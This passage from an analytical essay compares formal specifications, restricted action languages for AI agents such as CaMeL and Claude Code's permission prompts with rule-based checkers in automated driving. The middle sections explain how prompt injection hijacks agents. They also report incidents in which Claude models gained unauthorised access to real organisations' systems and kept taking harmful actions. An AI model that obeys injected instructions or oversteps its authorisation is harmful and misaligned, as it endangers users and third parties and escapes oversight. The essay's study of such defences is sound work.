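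The examples in the model's prompt had no conditions on the result, and the model was copying what it had seen, so these figures don't show that it was incapable of writing specifications. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own method, which rejects any program whose proof is not tied to a specification. Even with this method, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether AI can write specifications for real work. It takes 500 problems from public software projects and provides a formal specification for each. One problem concerned a plotting program that cut off part of a histogram. Its specification says that the frame must contain every point of the plot and that each side must touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a frame ten times too large would pass.

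Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the problems without a specification and 95% with a correct one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they constrained only part of the required behaviour. Failures were much more common on problems the model did not resolve.

Dickson expected major help with serious threats to come only from superintelligent AI, if at all. An AI model already writes an acceptable specification for more than half of a set of real software problems, which suggests that he was too pessimistic about software. His claim is harder to dismiss for physical systems. Ma and colleagues could test their formal versions of existing code against the real code on at least 100,000 inputs because code is easy to run repeatedly, but nobody can run a national power grid that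 many times to see where a model of it fails.

### Who checks the specification

AI has therefore moved the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck from drafting to checking. Writing a rule for XCON involved both drafting it and finding out whether it was right. Suppose that an expert spends eight hours drafting a specification and two hours checking it. If AI does the drafting, the expert's work falls from ten hours to two, though checking may take longer than before because the expert is now reading something that somebody else wrote. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people have to examine those carefully.

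*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to force every command from an AI system through a module that enforces safety rules. It offers a proof that even an infinitely intelligent AI system could not get around the module by attacking the software or the network. But the proof only covers whether the system will obey the rules. Whether obeying them is enough depends on a further assumption, that people can write rules adequate for foreseeable risks.

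Researchers can look for mistakes in a specification in several ways. Ma and colleagues first check that it rejects the original faulty code. They then make small changes to the correct code, such as replacing one operator with another, and check that the specification rejects most of the altered versions. Finally, AI auditors try to write a wrong program that passes or find a case where the specification disagrees with correct code. Vempaty and colleagues recommend turning the specification into a program and checking that it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

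McDermott collected exceptions for XCON in a similar way, by showing experts its mistakes. AI can now produce many possible mistakes before a system goes into use, which is a major advance for subjects where learning from real ones would be too dangerous. People still have to recognise the mistakes, and if the auditing models overlook the same problem as the model that wrote the specification, they may never produce the example that would reveal it.

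Some of the knowledge also has to come from people. A team that ARIA funded to model the supply of medicines began by interviewing more than 80 people in the industry. Ammann lists "tacit" knowledge and knowledge spread across several parties among the problems her programme is meant to solve. Forsythe had earlier criticised the builders of expert systems for overlooking both.

Ma and colleagues state that no method can guarantee that a formal specification matches what somebody meant in ordinary language. While building their own specifications, they could consult the correct repair for each problem and the tests that human programmers had written for it. The designer of a new safety specification, such as a rule about what a powerful AI system may do to a power grid, will have no correct answers to consult.

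## AI agents confined to a restricted action language

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment service. Designers can restrict an agent without a mathematical model of the world by making it write its intended actions in a small language and having a conventional program check each action before it happens. In tests, the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, blocks nearly all attempts to hijack an agent through the documents it reads, but it also blocks many tasks users want done. Agents that can run any command often complete more office work at lower cost, and many of their users switch off the remaining checks.

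### Why an agent may obey a document

A language model receives everything as text: the developer's rules, the user's request, and the contents of any email or web page it opens. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions to follow from information to use. Training teaches models to favour the user's instructions, but they do not always do so. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, somebody writes an instruction into a document, and an agent that reads the document may carry out the instruction with the user's accounts and permissions.

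In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that better training and attack detectors make injection harder but can't rule it out. Asking people to confirm each action is also risky, because tired people approve unsafe ones. They recommend designing the whole system so that a fooled model can do little harm. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should have no way to trigger a harmful action. They accept that such an agent can't do everything a user might ask.

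### How CaMeL handles one request

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), makes the agent plan before it reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main parts:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted subset of Python, a common programming language. It never sees untrusted data.
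- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date or an address. It has no tools.
- The interpreter, a conventional program, runs the plan, calls the tools and checks the security policies.

Suppose a user asks for today's schedule to go to their boss, John Doe, and supplies his address. The privileged model might write:

```
schedule = read_calendar("today")
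text = ask_quarantined_model("Make this a short email", schedule)
send_email("john.doe@company.com", text)
```

The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. John's address came from the user, so it counts as trusted. The schedule came from the calendar, where other people can add entries, so the schedule and the text based on it count as untrusted. Before the third line runs, the interpreter calls the policy for sending email, a short function that checks the labels and returns "allow" or "deny". If the policy requires only a trusted address, the email goes out.

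Suppose a stranger has hidden an instruction in a meeting invitation. The quarantined model may follow it, but that model has no tools, and the interpreter will run only the three lines written before the agent opened the calendar. The stranger can still change the text of the email to John, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out. CaMeL controls which actions the agent takes and where data can go, but it can't ensure that the data is true.

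A small change to the request leads to a refusal. If the user wants to write to Bob, whose address is somewhere in a team's chat history, the quarantined model has to find the address there. The address is then untrusted, so the same policy denies the message. The address is probably right, but the policy can check only where it came from.

### How many tasks the policies block

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for this problem, has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: a bank account, a travel service, an office and the messaging program Slack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives CaMeL's published result as 77% of tasks solved, only seven percentage points below the 84% for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an earlier figure of 67% for CaMeL.

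Nikolaou and colleagues found a much larger loss when they ran CaMeL themselves. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, also report much larger losses from their own runs of CaMeL.

| Source of the result | Tasks | Completed under CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | AgentDojo | 77% | 84% with no defence |
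| Nikolaou and colleagues | All 97 | 51% | None |
| *SecureClaw* | All 97 | 30% | 61% under SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues | 16 banking tasks, three runs each | 37.5% | 67% to 71% with CaMeL's policies off |

These results are not directly comparable, because the teams used different models and the *SecureClaw* run needed an adapted version of CaMeL's code. Garby and colleagues made the most informative comparison, because they kept the models and tasks the same and changed only the policies, though they also have their own design to promote. Turning the policies on cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The comparison used only 16 tasks, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the policies seem to reduce task completion far more than planning in advance does.

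Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL failed to complete 48 of 97 tasks. In 22 of these, the plan ran but did not do what the user wanted. The researchers expect a stronger planner to do better than the one they used, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. Policies blocked the other 26 tasks, and a better planner can't help when every way to do a task breaks a policy.

A policy that accepts only trusted data rules out tasks in which the user wants the agent to act on what an untrusted document says, as people do all the time when they pay a bill. Three of the banking tasks require the agent to do this, for example by reading a file and then taking a sensitive action based on its contents.

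The restriction does deliver what it promises. In the *SecureClaw* run, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, compared with four on SecureClaw.

Garby and colleagues tried to recover the lost tasks without giving up the checks. Their agent can mark chosen data as trusted, which they call endorsement, when it writes its plan and before it has read any real data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on, although the agent enforced only some of those policies. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. No rule about the origin of data can distinguish a real bill from a forged one if both arrive in an untrusted file.

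Somebody also has to write the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies needed for tools that change something in AgentDojo's four small settings, plus labelling rules for the output of 46 other functions. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies that nobody checks as a whole. They offer no measurements, but XCON's maintainers had the same trouble with competing rules. The work also continues as long as a company adds tools, because each new tool needs a policy.

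### Narrower designs and larger languages

CaMeL is one of the more flexible designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare. In the strictest design, the agent only picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. A customer-service assistant can work this way, sending people to the right settings page or finding a link to their last order. Nothing in the result can influence the agent, but the agent also can't use the result to decide what to do next.

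Other designs let a little information through. An agent that collects invoices can send each file to a separate model that may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but can't use it to make the agent open or send anything else. This works well because the agent needs only one bit from each file. An agent that has to summarise the invoices needs much more information from them, and an attacker can use the same channel.

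*CaMeLoT* extends what the policies can express. CaMeL checks one action at a time, so its policies have no natural way to require that an agent eventually close every support ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues check such rules against a map of the whole plan's possible steps before anything runs. In a test, their system caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that CaMeL could not express, so the test doesn't show how often such rules matter in practice. The check ignores the conditions that control loops and branches, so it can reject a safe plan because of a path the plan would never take.

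In a separate experiment, a language model turned each user's request into formal rules by choosing from a fixed set of forms. Every rule was well formed, but the model identified the required actions exactly for only 85 of the 97 tasks.

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that use a computer through its screen. A policy can examine an action such as "send email", but the effect of "click at this point" depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the advance plan but drops the policies. The plan has to cover every screen that might appear, including cookie notices and failed clicks. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

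They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the restriction, their agent solved 62 (57%) at least once in five attempts and 31 (28%) on a single attempt. A misleading screen could also steer the agent into a branch that the planner had written for a different situation, and the extra checks they tried did not reliably prevent this.

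*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that a better arrangement of the agents in a multi-agent system recovers some of the lost usefulness, up to a limit.

### General code against fixed tools

While security researchers were restricting what agents can do, others found that agents work better with more freedom. Early agents usually called tools one at a time by filling in a form with named fields. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) let models write Python programs instead. Success rates rose by up to 20 percentage points, and agents needed up to 30% fewer actions.

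Part of the advantage comes from combining steps, since a program can pass one tool's result to the next without calling the model again. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared programs with forms across 14 models. Programs led by 18.8 percentage points on chains of 12 or more steps and had no advantage on short chains. CaMeL's plans are programs too, so a restricted language can keep this benefit.

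The larger advantage comes from actions that nobody put on the list. A shell runs typed commands, so an agent with one can do almost anything the computer can. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared a shell called bash with fixed tools on two sets of office tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On simulated work at a software company, agents with fixed tools scored about 45%, and agents with only a shell scored 67% to 69%. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, the shell raised scores from about 40% to between 45% and 49%. Agents with the shell also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

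Mak and colleagues also tested a compromise similar to CaMeL's plan language, in which agents wrote programs that could call only the fixed tools. These agents scored 45% to 53% on the software-company tasks and 38% to 40% on the others, well below the shell in every case. Letting agents combine the fixed tools in a program helped much less than giving them a shell, so most of the shell's lead on these tasks seems to come from what the shell can do. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell this compromise. Mak and colleagues recommend it where security or compliance rules require a fixed list of tools, and recommend the shell where a company can isolate the agent.

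*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), a study by the software company ServiceNow, found an even larger gap. The researchers tested four models on three business platforms. Agents with a shell solved 73% to 79% of the tasks, compared with 33% to 39% for agents with ready-made tools. The number of tools explained little, since agents with 83 narrow tools on ServiceNow's own platform solved only 12% to 19% of the tasks. On another platform, they solved 56% to 69% with seven tools, including general ones for reading and changing any type of record. Giving agents one generic tool for sending requests to a platform closed nearly the whole gap.

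They used public tool collections without improving them, so a company that built tools for its own work could do better. More freedom doesn't always help. *MyPCBench* (2026) added a shell to agents that already worked through a computer's screen and found no clear gain or loss. These benchmarks also measure how many tasks agents finish, not how much damage they could do. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) cites research in which a code interface saved tokens but gave attackers more ways in.

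A tool that can send any request restricts an agent very little, even if it counts as one item on the list of allowed actions. Safety depends on how much each action can do, which is hard to judge from the length of the list.

### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run shell commands. Until August 2026, its default safeguard was to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

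A high approval rate can be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session and received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This drop suggests that frequent prompts make people less careful, although the testers were not working on their own projects and so had less to lose than real users.

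Many users avoid the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any program in Python or a similar language, which in practice allows almost anything. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study, says that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

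Anthropic's alternative was a sandbox, an isolated space where commands can do little damage. The company describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. This upkeep again pushes people towards the less restricted option.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presented for approval. This might favour a design like CaMeL, which produces a complete plan that a person can read before any of it runs. But people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

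Anthropic responded by having another model review each action. This classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude tried to go beyond what the user wanted. It became the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. It offers no guarantee, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

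Models have also become harder to fool without any such check. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an average of 0.09% of injection attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks off, and none succeeded with the classifier on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded with full access and 6% with its own automatic review. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, so attacks aimed directly at the new ones might succeed more often. If the results hold up, they weaken the case for CaMeL in everyday use. Its guarantee would justify a large loss of usefulness mainly where even a rare successful attack is unacceptable.

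### A limit that existed only in the instructions

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

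The statement about the internet had a similar effect to the closed-world assumption. If nothing outside the simulation is reachable, any company the model finds must be part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. One model eventually realised that it was and stopped. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

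The false statement was only one cause. When Anthropic reran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, kept taking harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes this to both biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task.

Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents are therefore evidence for enforcing restrictions rather than relying on descriptions of them. An enforced limit can also leave a record when an agent runs into it. In these incidents nothing stopped the models, and Anthropic did not identify the earliest one, from January 2026, until August.

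### How these workarounds differ from older ones

Users of NIKL, the description language without "or" or "not", moved whatever it could not express into separate code that its classifier did not check. Claude Code users do something similar when they write a rule that allows any Python program. In both cases, the restriction interfered with work people had to finish.

Agents also find workarounds by themselves. Bechard and colleagues asked one to order an iPad from a company catalogue. It found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it took the closest action available and filed a support ticket. This was harmless but did not complete the task.

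Garby and colleagues saw a more serious case when they ran CaMeL with its policies turned off. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which a fixed plan can't do because the planner hasn't read the file. The planner wrote a plan that read each instruction and called whichever tool matched it. Every line was legal in the restricted language, but together they let the file's author choose the agent's actions, which planning in advance was supposed to prevent.

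NIKL's programmers had to design and maintain their workarounds by hand, but a language model can write one in seconds, without the user asking for it or noticing. An attacker can also look for a request or document that makes the model write one. A restriction on an agent therefore has to withstand many more attempts to get around it than NIKL's did.

CaMeL also requires every action in a plan to pass a policy, however the planner arranges the plan, whereas NIKL's workarounds bypassed its checks. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed. CaMeL's users therefore gain considerable security in return for what they lose, unlike NIKL's users.

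That security has mostly been tested against outside attackers, with a planner that was trying to help. An AI system working against its user is a harder test, and AgentDojo doesn't include it. Garby and colleagues have the strongest theoretical result on this point, a computer-checked proof that their language enforces its rules on how information flows. They conclude that a plan without endorsements has no authority beyond its tools, even if the model that wrote it is fully compromised. That conclusion depends on people labelling every data source correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool. It also depends on leaving out endorsement, even though endorsement recovered many of the lost tasks, because a planner that can endorse data freely can declare anything trustworthy.

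## Automated driving: written rules against learned planners

Designs such as CaMeL are too new for anyone to know whether they will survive competition from less restricted agents. Automated driving has a longer commercial record, with rival companies, active regulators and crash reports. Automated cars used to choose their paths by rules that programmers wrote, but neural networks trained on recorded driving have largely replaced those rules. Mobileye, Waymo and Nvidia still run a separate system that can overrule the network, while Tesla describes no such system. Crash data suggest that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers in the areas they serve, but can't show how much the separate system contributes.

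### From written planners to learned ones

Early automated cars had a modular design, in which separate programs handled perception, prediction and planning. Perception turned sensor data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead. Prediction estimated where each object would go. The planner then chose a path, largely by following rules that programmers had written.

The planner could therefore use only a fixed set of facts about each object. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that a programmer decided how to represent each object, so the record for a vehicle might hold its type, speed and turn signal state. If the record for a pedestrian had no entry for where the person was looking, no planning rule could use that information.

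An end-to-end design uses one learned network to map sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and acceleration. During training, engineers compare the network's output with what a driver did and use the difference to adjust every part of the network. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, says in his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that the inputs for 30 seconds of driving come to roughly two billion tokens. The network has to reduce these to two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration.

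The British company Wayve chose this design in 2017, when most of its rivals had huge C++ programs with code for cases such as double-parked cars, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Tesla followed in early 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. In release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), Tesla says that a single network replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ for city streets. Tesla kept its hand-written highway code until the end of September 2024, Fortune (2025) reported.

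Elluswamy's main reason for the change is that it is very hard to write code that captures what people want. If a giant puddle covers the lane, a planner with written rules would normally keep out of the oncoming lane, but most people would drive around the puddle if the oncoming lane were clear. A programmer can add that exception, but will then need others, such as one for a chicken that has stopped halfway across the road. XCON's experts had the same difficulty listing exceptions.

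In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, describes the industry's early collections of specialised modules as unmaintainable at scale. Some of those modules were learned models, such as pedestrian detectors, so written rules were only part of the maintenance problem.

A learned planner can also copy people's bad habits. When Elon Musk demonstrated version 12, the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping, according to InsideEVs. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people actually stop. A programmer can require a full stop in a line or two of code, so written rules have an advantage where the law is exact and drivers routinely break it.

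### A rule for following distance

The best-known formal rules for automated driving come from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because they doubted that test driving could prove a car safe enough. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of driving and wanted machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

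RSS instead aims to prove that a car will never cause an accident. It formalises five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit someone from behind. To obey it, a car needs a gap to the car in front of at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

where

- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- ρ is the rear car's response time,
- a is the most it may accelerate during that time,
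- b is the braking it guarantees afterwards, and
- B is the hardest braking that the rule allows for in the front car.

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The first three terms give the rear car's worst-case stopping distance, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or about 45 mph. The response time is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². While responding, the rear car covers 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs 21² ÷ 8 = 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² or more, its braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the minimum gap to 22 m.

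The proof has two steps. First, if the two cars reach the same speed while braking, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore at the start or the end, and the formula keeps both above zero. Second, the rear car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond within time ρ and brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It cannot hit the front car during this response, and the next one begins from a safe position. The car can therefore drive safely for any length of time by checking only its present situation.

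*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the RSS distances for cars travelling in the same direction and, separately, for cars approaching each other.

All these proofs depend on the chosen parameters. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m. A rear car that started 40 m behind and did only what RSS requires would hit it at about 6 m/s. Designers can allow for harder braking, but the larger gaps take up road space. The last column below gives the flow of five-metre cars in one lane, all travelling at 20 m/s and spaced at the minimum distance.

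| Rear car's guaranteed braking | Front car's hardest braking | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m | 2,670 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,430 |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters. That seems wise, because a company that chose its own could let its cars follow others more closely just by making optimistic assumptions about how well they brake on a wet road.

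RSS also doesn't promise that a car will avoid every accident. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a driverless shuttle that came up behind a tractor-trailer. The truck slowly backed up, and its driver expected the shuttle to do the same, but the shuttle could not reverse and they collided. A rule about responsibility would probably blame the truck, but assigning blame does not protect the people in the shuttle.

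### What can overrule the network

Mobileye uses RSS to check the actions that an AI-based planner proposes. If the checker finds an action unsafe, the car makes the proper response instead, such as braking. Mobileye calls this arrangement "doer-checker" in its slides for a meeting at NIST, the US standards agency. The checker is similar to the gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI, and its world model is small enough to write as a few equations.

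Mobileye's *Driving the physical AI evolution* still lists "mathematical safety models" alongside a learned driving policy. Mobileye has also developed a slower model that interprets unusual scenes. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* explains that this model can make the car more cautious or more likely to yield, but doesn't control the steering or brakes.

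Waymo also checks each proposed path. Its main model is trained end to end, but *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the model produces two kinds of internal output. Learned lists of numbers carry the detail needed for driving, and a compact description of objects and road layout lets the system check a path while the car is moving. A rule about following distance needs a distance and two speeds, so a company that wants to enforce it has to keep a small vocabulary of such quantities for the checker, even if the network drives better with a richer one.

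Waymo's checker blocks any path from the learned planner that breaks hard limits based on physics and traffic law. Waymo describes the checker as "AI-based" and says that it uses reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify which parts are written rules. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the checker's decisions depend on written rules, and any learned parts can make mistakes of their own.

Nvidia runs two complete driving systems. In a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang said that an evaluator lets the end-to-end network, Alpamayo, drive when it is confident that the network can do so safely. Otherwise, a simpler classical system takes over. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the same pairing in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The classical system is fully traceable, but Huang said it took six or seven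 years to build, which is a long time for a backup. The protection also depends on the evaluator, because if it accepts a bad plan, the classical system does not take over.

Alpamayo also generates a written explanation of each action. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) suggests that these explanations could allow safety checks while the car is driving. The checks would work only if the explanations match the path the car takes, and the researchers train the model for that consistency.

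Wayve's approach is less clear. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in one of the company's diagrams but couldn't find out how it works. Wayve has written about training an "innate safety reflex", which sounds like a learned component. There is no public evidence that written rules can reject its network's plans.

Tesla runs copies of its network on two chips that cross-check each other. This protects against a broken chip, but two copies of the same network will probably make the same mistake. The network can also output the objects it has detected and a description of the scene, which engineers use to trace errors. In his talk, Elluswamy describes no rule that can veto a path, although Tesla may have limits in its code that it hasn't described.

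Rules have probably lasted longer as checks than as planners because a checker needs far fewer of them. It only has to cover what a car must never do, and many of those limits come from physics, which is the same in every city. By the measure used for XCON, few of these rules need changing each year. Rules based on traffic law need more upkeep because the law varies from place to place.

### What the checker can't see

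A distance rule can protect only against objects the car has detected. Cummings gives the example of a motorcycle lying on the road after a crash, which a vision system may not recognise as a motorcycle. Researchers have also used four small stickers to make a vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. If the planner and checker share one list of objects, neither can account for an object missing from it.

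Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want at least two independent systems to detect each object. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing, compared with a billion hours for the whole car. The estimate depends on the two systems failing independently, but bad weather can impair several sensors at once. Waymo combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and radar, which works through heavy rain and fog.

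Learned models can also supply caution that the rules lack. In one of Waymo's examples, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear. A distance rule would let the car drive past. A model trained using Google's Gemini can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn around. Cummings argued in 2021 that machine learning could not reason from context in this way, and that engineers could not keep collecting data to fill every gap. Her criticism of learned perception still partly holds, but newer models have made her claim about context out of date.

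### What the crash records can show

The most extensive comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself. Its analysis (Waymo, 2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles in five areas, up to March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The analysis counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's later analysis (2026) extends the record to 270 million miles.

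These 220 million miles are enough to compare injuries but too few to compare deaths precisely, because human drivers would have only about seven fatal accidents over that distance at the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed. The cars' software also changed during that time, so the figures cover a series of systems, not just the latest one.

An earlier peer-reviewed comparison used insurance claims instead of Waymo's crash reports. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no claims for bodily injury. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reviewed Waymo's research and called the results encouraging.

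Elluswamy says that over 10 billion miles, driving with Tesla's Full Self-Driving was twice as safe as driving manually with active safety features. This is the company's main safety figure, but it is for supervised driving, so it reflects the software and an attentive person together. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and may do so more often on easy roads.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has opened several investigations into Tesla. In October 2025, it began examining 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic, according to the news agency Xinhua. The reports involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In 2026, NHTSA started evaluating a petition that alleges speeding by Tesla's robotaxis (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, NHTSA, 2026). It has not yet decided whether the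 allegation is correct. Hill and Parkinson note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn.

Written rules could in principle prevent such violations, since red lights and speed limits are easy to define. But a rule against running red lights works only if the car recognises the light. Some owners complained that Tesla's system misread signals, and others that it did not stop fully, so both perception and planning may be at fault.

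None of these records can show that a rule layer makes cars safer. Waymo's driverless cars and Tesla's supervised ones differ in their sensors, maps, operating areas and human supervision as well as their checks. A fair test would keep the car and the roads the same and switch only the checker on and off, as researchers did with CaMeL's policies. Engineers could do this in simulation without endangering anyone.

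Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that stricter standards would also favour Waymo because of its head start in testing.

Tesla's switch to a learned planner on highways is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Musk had praised an exponential improvement in the software, but Fortune explained that data for the older version included builds with hand-written highway code. Counting only builds after the switch made the improvement look much more gradual. This suggests that the learned planner needed fewer interventions than the written one. However, the data came from a website that tracks drivers' reports, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that intervention rates depend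 heavily on road difficulty. Even if the improvement was real, it only supports replacing a written planner and doesn't show that written checks can be removed.

### Limits on where cars may drive

Companies can also restrict the situations a car will meet, which keeps them close to those the designers have tested. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, which can include particular streets, speeds and weather. Waymo (2020) paired this limit with a fallback called the minimal risk condition, in which the car comes to a safe stop if it can't continue.

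Detailed maps help Waymo prepare for a new area, but roads change, so the maps need upkeep. Waymo automates much of this work and treats the map as only one source of information, so that a car can respond to a temporary stop sign that isn't on the map.

These limits have widened quickly. By mid-2026 Waymo was selling driverless rides in cities including Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin (Auto Connected Car News, *Mobileye to Mobilize it Own Robotaxis in US in 2027*, 2026). In August it opened its service to everyone in Houston (Waymo, 2026). Tesla started a limited robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 and had added Houston and Dallas by June 2026. Waymo's 94% figure comes from five areas, so it is weaker evidence of how safely Waymo's cars will drive in new areas.

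Tesla's supervised software has much looser geographical limits. It runs on 1.3 million cars in countries from Canada to South Korea, and Elluswamy says it drove in China before Tesla had trained it on any Chinese data. But a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla therefore leaves much of the work of recognising the system's limits to the driver, as MYCIN's builders left it to physicians. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility.

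Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over if the network makes a mistake. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026) of how Tesla certified the car, including Tesla's decisions that some federal safety standards did not apply.

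## What the restrictions cost, who paid and when they lasted

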